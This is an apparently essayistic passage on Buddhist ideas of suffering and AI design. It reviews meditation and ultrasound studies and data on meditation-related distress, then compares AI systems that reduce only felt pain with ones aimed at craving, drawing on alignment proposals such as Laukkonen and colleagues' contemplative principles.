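The two studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Lord, Sanguinetti and colleagues gave people a single session of focused ultrasound in a laboratory (*Transcranial focused ultrasound to the posterior cingulate cortex modulates default mode network*, 2024), and Cain, Brandmeyer and colleagues compared three brain targets (*Facilitating Meditation with Focused Ultrasound Neuromodulation*, 2024). Ehmann, Lord and colleagues then used the device at a ten-day silent retreat (*Enhancing Meditative Development with Transcranial Focused Ultrasound*, 2025), and Lord, Lord and colleagues combined it with a two-week course for beginners (*Facilitating Mindfulness Training with Ultrasonic Neuromodulation*, 2026).

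| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord and colleagues, 2024 | 30 healthy people, mostly young | Half had an unplugged device | Mindfulness rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them | About an hour |
| Cain and colleagues, 2024 | 10 experienced meditators | Each also had a sham session | Deeper meditation with one target, the caudate, but not with the posterior cingulate | Same session |
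| Ehmann and colleagues, 2025 | 28 experienced meditators | Their own days without ultrasound | More equanimity and concentration reported on ultrasound days | None in the long term |
| Lord and colleagues, 2026 | 24 beginners | Randomised control group | Brain changes went with more acceptance and longer voluntary practice | Two-week course |

Without a sham treatment for comparison, the rise in mindfulness after ultrasound in the 2024 laboratory study would have looked like a success. People who had real ultrasound agreed more strongly with the statement "I lost all sense of ego", but this was one of 21 statements, and the researchers don't seem to have corrected for testing so many. Participants who had felt any effects said they were back to normal within about an hour, and even a genuine loss of the sense of self differs from insight if the old way of seeing things returns that soon.

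The retreat study had no sham treatment, so the meditators presumably knew which days they received ultrasound. Ten days of silent practice would probably have raised their mindfulness scores without any device. Their reports of equanimity are still relevant to craving, but a silent retreat has few of the things that usually provoke it. The researchers also did not follow the meditators for long after they went home.

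The 2026 trial is more informative because it had a randomised control group and recorded how long people chose to meditate. If ultrasound makes beginners practise more, they are still doing the work themselves, which even a strict reader of the Dhammapada could accept. But the trial had only 24 participants, and greater acceptance during a two-week course might not last.

Researchers also want to use brain scans to measure progress, but they disagree about what to look for. Lord and colleagues (2026) report that long-term meditators typically show a separation between two brain networks, one active in self-related thought and the other in deliberate control. Ganesan and colleagues cite several studies that associate meditation with stronger links between parts of these networks while people are resting. Both could be right, since the brain works differently at rest and during meditation.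 But a scan can't yet show that someone has become less ignorant in the Buddhist sense.

No trial has tested whether anyone reached liberation. Researchers have no agreed test even for stream-entry, the first stage of awakening, and the texts describe liberation as permanent, so confirming it would take years. It would be easier to test whether craving weakens. Researchers could assign some people to an AI teacher for a year and others to a fixed set of recordings, then withdraw both and wait six months. They could then ask each participant how long they resented a real setback, and check the answer with someone in the same household. If resentment passed sooner in the AI group, the AI teacher's benefit would have lasted at least six months after people stopped using it.

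### Distress that comes with meditation

Meditators quite often report distress, but the rates depend heavily on how they are asked. The table combines figures from several sources. *Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices* (Simonsson, Jiwani and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of single sessions and cites a survey of American adults. Beloborodova and colleagues provide the rates for apps, and *Childhood trauma and subclinical PTSD symptoms predict adverse effects and worse outcomes* (2025) reports those for a type of eight-week mindfulness program led by people.

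| Practice | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One session of 5 or 10 minutes, or the same time online | A distressing experience | 4.1% |
| App for two weeks (students) | A challenging, difficult or distressing experience | 27.9% |
| App for four weeks (adults) | A distressing experience | 10.1% |
| Mindfulness program | An unpleasant experience related to meditation | 58% |
| Mindfulness program | Lasting bad effects | 6–14% |
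| Any meditation, over a lifetime | A challenging, difficult or distressing experience | 32.3% |

Some of the difference between the two app trials probably comes from the wording of their questions. Beloborodova and colleagues dropped "challenging" and "difficult" from the question they asked the adults, because an activity such as learning the violin can be both without harming most people. On a checklist of specific experiences, 42% of the same adults ticked at least one, but they rated some, such as greater sensitivity to sound, as pleasant. About 3% of the adults and 6.7% of the students said their experiences had made it harder to function, usually for a day or less.

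Short meditations may not cause much of this distress. Simonsson and colleagues randomly assigned 5,049 American and British adults to a short meditation or to using the internet as usual. The meditators were no more likely to report a distressing experience, and were less likely to end up in a worse mood. Ten-minute sessions led to more reports of distress than five-minute ones, but this comparison seems to have included the internet users, so the difference may reflect the length of the task rather than the meditation. Only about 2.5% of participants did not answer the question about distress.

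The evidence from longer app use is weaker. Beloborodova and colleagues found no significant difference in distress between the adults who had meditated and 47 who had heard only a five-minute introduction or the lessons. But these 47 had chosen not to meditate, and with so few people the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Among the students, initial levels of anxiety, depression, loneliness and experiential avoidance best predicted distress, while minutes of practice made no clear difference.

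Simonsson and colleagues also used machine learning to predict who would have a distressing experience, based on what people had said about themselves beforehand. Given one person who had such an experience and one who didn't, their model would rate the first as higher risk about 73% of the time. An AI teacher could use such predictions to offer people at higher risk a shorter or gentler practice. But because distressing experiences were so rare, most of the people the model flagged would not have had one.

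Some people have serious problems during or soon after intensive meditation. *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* (2019) summarises interviews, published in *The varieties of contemplative experience* (2017), with 60 Western Buddhists, most of them meditation teachers. The researchers chose people who had run into difficulties, so the results don't show how common such difficulties are. Of the 60, 73% had been moderately or severely impaired in some part of their lives, and 17% reported suicidality. For 72%, the trouble had begun during or soon after a retreat.

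### When training hurts before it helps

Some Buddhists expect meditation to become unpleasant before it frees anyone. In Buddhaghosa's account of insight, the meditator sees formations dissolve, then sees them as terrifying, dangerous and unattractive, and only later regards them with equanimity. Mahasi Sayadaw, a twentieth-century Burmese monk whose method many Western teachers follow, named three of these stages fearfulness, misery and disgust. Buddhaghosa denied that the insight itself is frightening, so a very skilled meditator may get through these stages calmly, though many others evidently don't.

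If these accounts are right, a program that reduces craving may increase painful suffering for a while. In an invented example, a woman rates her distress at 4 out of 10 in an ordinary week. Under an AI teacher's guidance, it rises to 6 for eight weeks and then settles at 3. The training adds 16 points of distress over those eight weeks. Her distress is then one point lower each week than before the training, so offsetting the increase takes another 16 weeks.

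| Total distress after | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 48 | 60 |
| 24 weeks | 96 | 96 |
| 52 weeks | 208 | 180 |

A system would advise her not to start if it judged its advice by the next three months, but to persevere if it judged by the next year. An eight-week trial would record only harm. A longer horizon would help only if her distress eventually falls, which the system can't predict in the eighth week. The app trials offer little evidence on this, since a few weeks of short sessions are unlikely to take anyone to the stages that Buddhaghosa described.

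The opposite mistake, believing that misery is a sign of progress, is more dangerous because a teacher can then interpret any harm as success and urge a suicidal student to keep going. Buddhist traditions warn against this and, as Beloborodova and colleagues point out, distinguish distress that comes with progress from conditions that need treatment, such as "Zen sickness". The distress in the student trial looks more like the students' existing problems than a stage of insight, since it correlated with how anxious and depressed they had been at the start.

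An AI teacher should therefore tell people about the risk before they begin and let them decide how much discomfort to accept. Several nights of lost sleep, inability to work or thoughts of suicide are good reasons to stop at once and get help from a person, whatever stage the student has reached, but brief unease that the student can work through is not. Support matters most between lessons, because some evidence suggests that adverse effects are more common after the initial instruction, when meditators outside monasteries often have no teacher or companions to turn to (*The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation*, 2026).

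## What a system that reduced only felt pain would miss

An AI system could be built solely to minimize people's felt pain, meaning any unpleasant experience that they notice and could report. This includes mental distress, so the system would not overlook the second arrow. It could still miss some of what Buddhists mean by suffering, depending on the person it is helping, though for at least one kind of person it would miss nothing.

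The table compares a system that reduces only felt pain with two more ambitious ones, listing what each would try to reduce in six people. A "pain-and-loss system" would also try to reduce loss and dissatisfaction, which belong to the suffering of change. A "full system" would do all of this and also try to weaken craving and ignorance, because on Asaṅga's reading conditioned suffering can't be reduced without weakening them.

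| Person | Pain system | Pain-and-loss system | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient whose drugs work but who dreads a relapse | The dread | The dread, and the risk that relief will end | Also the demand that relief last |
| A healthy rich person who enjoys life | Nothing | Possible losses, and pleasures that don't satisfy | Also craving and ignorance |
| A liberated person with backache | The backache | The backache | The backache |
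| A patient who feels pain without being troubled | Nothing, if it goes by unpleasantness | Losses elsewhere in life | Also craving and ignorance |
| Someone in a neutral mood | Nothing | Nothing at that moment | Craving and ignorance |
| A meditator in a distressing phase | The distress | The distress | The distress, but not at the cost of useful practice |

### Where the three systems disagree

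Suppose the patient who dreads a relapse has arthritis that has responded well to a new drug. Most nights he lies awake for an hour worrying that it will stop working. The dread is unpleasant and he could report it, so all three systems would respond to it. A short-sighted pain system might give him a sleeping pill. A pain system that looked a year ahead would also find out which drug to try next, because a relapse would hurt, and it might teach him to worry less about things he can't control. The further ahead a pain system looks, the more it behaves like the other two systems, since losses hurt and craving makes them hurt more.

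The rich person is therefore a better test. Suppose she lives to ninety, loses nothing she cares about and dies in her sleep. A pain system that could foresee all this would leave her alone. A full system would have tried to weaken her craving because she was in danger all her life, even though the danger never materialized. Buddhists who believe in rebirth can add that she may be less fortunate in her next life. Without rebirth, the best argument for helping her is that nobody could have known how lucky she would be. That argument is good, but it could also justify help from a pain system, because it concerns the risk of future pain.

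Her dissatisfaction is harder to assess. She may spend each holiday planning the next one. If this makes her restless and she notices, the restlessness is felt pain, but it is so mild that a pain system would probably ignore it and help sicker people instead. If she doesn't notice, a pain-and-loss system could still detect that she always wants something more after getting what she wanted. This is probably a misfortune, but it seems a small one because she is enjoying herself.

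A liberated person has no craving or ignorance, so the systems would do the same for them. Only physical pain, such as a backache, is left to reduce, and relieving it might be a complete treatment. Writers who hold that pain without aversion is not suffering would have to say that this person has no suffering to reduce, which is hard to reconcile with the Buddha's asking to lie down when his back ached.

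A patient with pain asymbolia might rate a pinprick 6 out of 10 for intensity and 0 for unpleasantness. A system that tried to lower the intensity would treat something that doesn't bother him, while one that went by unpleasantness would do nothing, although he may need someone to stop him from injuring himself. Some arahants, or fully liberated people, might give similar ratings, so neither rating would distinguish them from this patient, whose brain injury has presumably not stopped him from wanting a promotion or resenting his brother.

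A system that reduced only felt pain would find nothing to reduce in the woman in the armchair, who feels neither pleasure nor pain. Astral Codex Ten's *In What Sense Is Life Suffering?* defends the claim that she is suffering by comparing feeling to temperature. Hot and cold are physically just different amounts of heat, though people talk about them as two things with room temperature in between. Even a winter night in Alaska, at fifty below zero Fahrenheit, is about 228 kelvins above absolute zero. On this view, feelings would likewise be different amounts of suffering, so a neutral mood or even great pleasure would contain some, and absolute zero would be nirvana. The essay presents this as an idea from present-day meditators, without claiming to give the orthodox answer.

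If the comparison with temperature is right, a system that reduces felt pain needs only a better scale. The woman would score perhaps 40 instead of 0, and a system that kept lowering her score would continue past comfort towards nirvana. But physicists could infer absolute zero from the behaviour of gases, whereas the evidence for a zero of suffering is mostly what meditators say. Vasubandhu's objection to treating pleasure as mere relief also applies to the comparison. Asaṅga's explanation is more plausible, and no scale of how she feels now would detect the latent tendencies he described.

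The systems would give opposite advice only in the meditator's case. A pain system with a short horizon would tell her to stop, and a pain-and-loss system probably would too. A full system might encourage her to continue if her craving was weakening, though it would need the same limits on distress as any other AI teacher.

### The argument that pain is the wrong target

Baker thinks the usual way of living, trying to get what we want and avoid what we don't, goes wrong even when it succeeds. On Baker's account of Buddhism, it rarely makes anyone feel at home in the world for long, and over time it tends to bring more dissatisfaction than satisfaction. Baker's deepest objection is that it aims at the wrong thing, because how well a person's life goes depends mainly on how they respond to what happens, and pleasure and pain are at best correlated with the good.

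On this view, the good is a way of living with wisdom, compassion, friendliness and equanimity, and without delusion, aversion or craving. Someone who lived like this could meet an old friend or a terminal diagnosis with the same warmth and lack of fear. The rest of us crave and resent less for a while when the world suits us, so comfort often accompanies something good. But the improvement depends on the comfort, and people can spend their lives trying to stay comfortable.

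Baker supports this with a discourse on eight "worldly conditions", which come in pairs: gain and loss, status and disgrace, praise and censure, pleasure and pain. An untrained person welcomes the first of each pair and rebels against the second. A wise person sees that all eight change and does neither. A system that reduced only felt pain would try to protect people from loss, disgrace, censure and pain, because all four hurt. It would have no reason to interfere with their eagerness for the other four, at least until that eagerness led to pain.

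This explains well why a perfectly comfortable life might still lack something. But Baker also attributes to Buddhists the stronger view that only the aversion to a painful experience is bad, which Channa's case makes hard to accept. If both pain and people's responses to it matter, a system that reduced only felt pain would address part of the problem. On the stronger view, it would help only where reducing pain also reduced aversion.

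Baker also raises the "samsaric futility problem" (*saṃsāra* is the cycle of rebirth). Even if someone became the happiest person in the world, or the whole Earth became a utopia, traditional Buddhists would expect everyone there to die and be reborn into dukkha, so any help that leaves craving in place gives only temporary relief. Baker thinks people can help without becoming bodhisattvas, for example by supporting monasteries or researching which meditation techniques work. An AI system could contribute a lot to that research, even if it made a poor teacher.

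Harris approaches the question through theories of welfare, which try to explain what ultimately makes a life go well for the person living it. On mental-state theories, only experiences matter. The best known of these is hedonism, which identifies welfare with pleasure and the absence of pain. On desire theories, a life goes well when people get what they want, or what they would want if rational and well informed. On objective-list theories, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether they want them or not.

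Harris thinks Buddhist texts leave open which theory of well-being is correct, though their emphasis on ending suffering may seem to favor a mental-state theory. Buddhists praise nirvana and the virtues that lead to it, but they don't say whether these are good because of how they feel, because people want them, or for their own sake. The three forms of suffering still place strict limits on each theory.

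| Theory | What the three forms exclude | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state | Most ordinary pleasures, because craving accompanies them | States of mind free from craving and pain |
| Desire | Wants that depend on mistaking passing things for lasting ones | What someone who understood suffering would want, without clinging to it |
| Objective list | Career, family life and secular knowledge as people usually value them | Virtues that lead to liberation, and perhaps freedom from suffering |

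The desire theory is still defensible because a person can want something without craving it. Harris borrows the example of the Buddha setting out on his daily alms round. The Buddha intends to collect food, so he wants something in an ordinary sense, but he isn't desperate for a particular result.

Relieving pain would be worthwhile on all three remaining theories. Supporters of a mental-state theory would value it directly, supporters of a desire theory would value it because nearly everyone wants it, and supporters of an objective-list theory could add it to their list. But none of them would accept that relieving pain is all there is to welfare.

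The philosopher Robert Nozick made a well-known objection to hedonism that doesn't depend on Buddhist premises. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked by stimulating their brains, and he thought most people would refuse to plug in for life. If he was right, they care about more than how their lives feel. A system designed only to reduce felt pain would still have strong reason to plug them in. A Buddhist could add that someone in the machine would probably be more ignorant than before, because the lasting pleasures they clung to would be produced by a program.

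Harris goes further and concludes that careers, families and sensual pleasures are "not themselves worth having", because they involve several forms of suffering. That seems too strong. A marriage can include some jealousy, end in bereavement and still have been worth having, much as Baker's masterpiece is worth reading despite its typo.

Harris also acknowledges that, under the desire theory, someone who fully understood how worldly pursuits disappoint people and still wanted them would be better off getting them, provided the desire didn't come from a mistake. Harris suggests that Buddhists could deny that such a person exists. But Lele could be such a person, having granted that everything in life may be dukkha and chosen marriage anyway. A Buddhist would have to show that Lele is mistaken about something, and it isn't obvious what the mistake would be.

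### The case for relieving pain first

A person with a kidney stone needs help immediately and can't think calmly about impermanence until the pain eases. Hardly anyone, Buddhist or not, would doubt that the pain is bad. Even *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI systems should do much more than prevent harm, notes that pain is more immediate and universal than living well. It also says that it is easier to specify what a system must avoid than what a good life is.

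Patients can usually report how much something hurts. Their ratings are imperfect, but doctors can act on them and see whether the ratings change. People can't rate their own ignorance in the same way, because anyone who could do so accurately would already have lost some of it.

Infants and animals can't train their minds by following the eightfold path, so helping a newborn with colic or a calf with a broken leg means treating their bodies or changing their circumstances. If mental training were the only help worth giving, Buddhists could offer them nothing, which would fit poorly with trying to be compassionate towards all sentient beings.

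For those who think pain is bad only when a creature is averse to it, it matters which animals can feel aversion. Baker finds it extremely plausible that cows, chickens, pigs and fish can. But some species may feel pain without being able to feel aversion, so Buddhists who hold this view might care about slightly fewer animals than people who count all pain as bad. A system that reduced only felt pain would help any animal that seemed to be in pain, without having to settle which ones feel aversion. That is the safer policy when nobody knows what a crab's pain is like.

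Many adults are also in no position to train. Someone with a chronic illness may have enough energy to cook dinner or to meditate, but not both, and may reasonably prioritize keeping their job over equanimity. The people who would gain most from practice often have little time or strength for it. For them, pain relief may have to come first, even if the full system's aim is the right one.

For beings who crave, pain is also a fair stand-in for suffering in the narrower sense that some meditation teachers use. They sometimes express the relation between the two as a formula:

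suffering = pain × resistance

Resistance is how far a person refuses to accept the pain. If someone has a pain of 8 and a resistance of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying the two gives a suffering of 4. A drug that halves the pain reduces the suffering to 2, and so does training that halves the resistance. As long as resistance stays the same, suffering rises and falls in proportion to pain, so a system that reduced only pain would also reduce suffering. But if years of quick relief left the person unable to tolerate discomfort and resistance rose to 1, the suffering would return to 4 even with the drug.

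The formula is only a rough guide to ordinary pain. It gives zero suffering when there is no pain, so it leaves out the rich woman's dissatisfaction, and zero when there is no resistance, so it would also give zero for Channa's headache.

Relying on a single measure becomes riskier as a system gets better at changing that measure. Laukkonen and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI system trained to maximise one proxy for well-being, such as happiness or productivity, may distort the life it is meant to improve. The same is true of pain ratings. A nurse who asks about pain twice a day will do little harm by relying on the answers. A system that could rearrange someone's job, friendships and evenings to keep the ratings low might remove everything difficult from their life, including things they would later have been glad they did. The arguments for starting with pain are strong, but they don't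 support ignoring everything else.

### How much of the doctrine a non-Buddhist has to accept

A critic may object that the deeper forms of suffering concern only Buddhists. A Catholic or an atheist has no reason to believe in a cycle of rebirth, or to think that experience breaks down into events that vanish as soon as they occur. If an AI system treated contented people as sufferers on such grounds, it would be acting on religious beliefs that most of them don't share. Pain relief seems to avoid this problem, because almost everyone already wants it.

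The objection holds for some of the doctrine. People who don't accept Buddhist premises have little reason to believe that a pleasant life leads to terrible later lives, that whatever depends on causes is suffering, or that anyone can be permanently free of craving. A system for the general public should not rely on any of these claims.

Other parts don't depend on religious belief. People lose what they love, getting what they want often fails to end the wanting, and those who insist that things stay as they are tend to take change badly. The Stoic Epictetus would have agreed with most of this. These observations justify offering people help with craving, but not pressing it on them. If there is no rebirth, the training also has to do enough good within one lifetime to justify the effort, and for some people it may not.

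*Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) responds to the similar worry that Buddhist principles would smuggle religion into the design of AI. It points out that mindfulness programs have turned contemplative ideas into secular treatments that researchers can test. These programs adapt the techniques but often change the aim. A patient on a mindfulness course usually wants less stress, whereas a monk wants an end to craving. A secular program may therefore leave out the aim that distinguishes a full system from one that reduces only felt pain.

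### What AI researchers have proposed

Most researchers who have brought Buddhist ideas to AI have wanted it to do something other than reduce felt pain. In *Artificial Intelligence in Buddhist Perspective* (2008), Somparn Promta and Kenneth Einar Himma argue that Buddhists can regard AI as good only as a means to something else. Designers can build it, like most tools, to satisfy sensory desires and the instinct to survive, or they can build it to help people rise above those desires and instincts. Promta and Himma consider the second aim more worthwhile, and suspect that most developers try to satisfy desire without having thought about it.

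Their preferred machine would address the user's own suffering and come close to a full system. If it worked, it would reduce conditioned suffering and the part of the suffering of change that comes from craving. But the contrast between serving desires and overcoming them is too sharp. A machine that gets food to hungry people serves a survival instinct, and the poor man in Āḷavi had to eat before he could understand the Buddha's teaching.

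Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, are more concerned with what an AI system itself cares about. People usually define intelligence as the ability to reach goals or solve problems. Doctor and colleagues propose the slogan "intelligence as care" and want designers to use the bodhisattva's vow, a commitment to free all beings from suffering, as a guiding principle. They expect care and intelligence to grow together, because a system that tries to relieve a wider range of suffering has to take more of the world into account.

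The vow covers all three forms of dukkha, so a system that kept it would have a reason to help the woman in the armchair as well as the man with arthritis. But the proposal is about the AI's motives, which relieve suffering only if the system acts on them. It would still have to choose between adjusting the woman's cushions and teaching her to notice her anger, and it couldn't work out from the vow alone which would help more.

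A Buddhist teacher writing in Tricycle doubts that designers could build a Buddhist ethic into AI, and says that redefining intelligence as care may be "too little too late". The teacher puts more hope in *appamāda*, a vigilance about not causing harm that the writer Stephen Batchelor also translates as "care", and wants developers and users to practise it themselves. One advantage is that nobody needs to know whether a machine can have compassion. But vigilant developers could still build a system that aimed only at comfort if they thought comfort was harmless.

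Laukkonen and colleagues (2025) go into much more detail about how to shape an AI's conduct and recommend four principles. Mindfulness means the system monitors its own reasoning for harmful aims. Emptiness means it treats its goals and beliefs as provisional. Non-duality means it doesn't regard itself as fundamentally separate from others, and boundless care means it tries to reduce everyone's suffering.

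One proposal expresses emptiness mathematically by raising a system's prior beliefs to a power, α. When α is 1, the prior beliefs count in full, and when it is lower, they count for less. Suppose a system starts out nine to one in favour of a plan, then receives evidence that favours dropping it by four to one. With α at 1, the odds become nine to four in favour, so the system continues. With α at 0.5, the starting odds shrink to three to one, the evidence brings them to three to four, and the system drops the plan. This resembles holding a view without clinging to it. It makes the system less fixed in its beliefs, but its users may crave as much as before.

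Boundless care is the principle most directly concerned with other people's suffering. Laukkonen and colleagues say one way to implement it is to have the AI model other agents and give great weight to their distress signals. On its own, this would work much like a system that reduced only felt pain, because comfortable people send no distress signals. But they add two safeguards that such a system lacks. The AI should recognise that some suffering is necessary for a longer-term good, as when parents raise a child, and it should avoid "dumb compassion", which includes helping without insight into the causes of distress. The first safeguard might stop the AI from advising every unhappy meditator to give up. The second could lead it to look for craving, though it would need a way to detect craving.

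Their pilot experiment tested only the AI's behavior. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 100 prompts from a benchmark of harmful requests, with and without instructions based on the principles. Another AI program scored the answers for safety, and most versions of the instructions produced significantly better scores. Safer answers to questions about self-harm could well spare someone pain, but the experiment had no users, so it couldn't measure any change in suffering.

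Laukkonen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to support human flourishing while remaining safe, and they want users and communities to decide what flourishing means. They mention the Buddhist view that flourishing is liberation from craving and misperception, but only as one view among many. The form of dukkha such a system reduced would therefore depend on who was using it. A user who asked for a more comfortable life might get only a reduction in painful suffering, while one who wanted to become less possessive could ask for help with that.

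Laukkonen and colleagues suggest two measures that a full system could use. One is whether people move from impulsive wants to ones they endorse on reflection, and the other is whether an AI helps them build skills they can eventually use without it. A person who no longer needed a chatbot's encouragement to let an insult pass would do well on both. These measures come closer to testing for craving than a distress score does, but neither is a test of it, since someone who craves wealth can reflect for years on how to get richer.

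Letting users define flourishing poses a problem from a Buddhist point of view, because if ignorance distorts what people want, it will also distort what they ask an AI to do. The leper in the Buddha's comparison, for example, would have asked for more charcoal. Laukkonen and colleagues don't want a system that only satisfies preferences, but they also warn against one that imposes goals on people for their own good. The danger of imposition seems greater here, because a contented person can't easily refute a machine that tells them they are suffering without knowing it. A system could still tell the leper that his sores were treatable, offer to find a physician, and leave him to decide whether to take the medicine.
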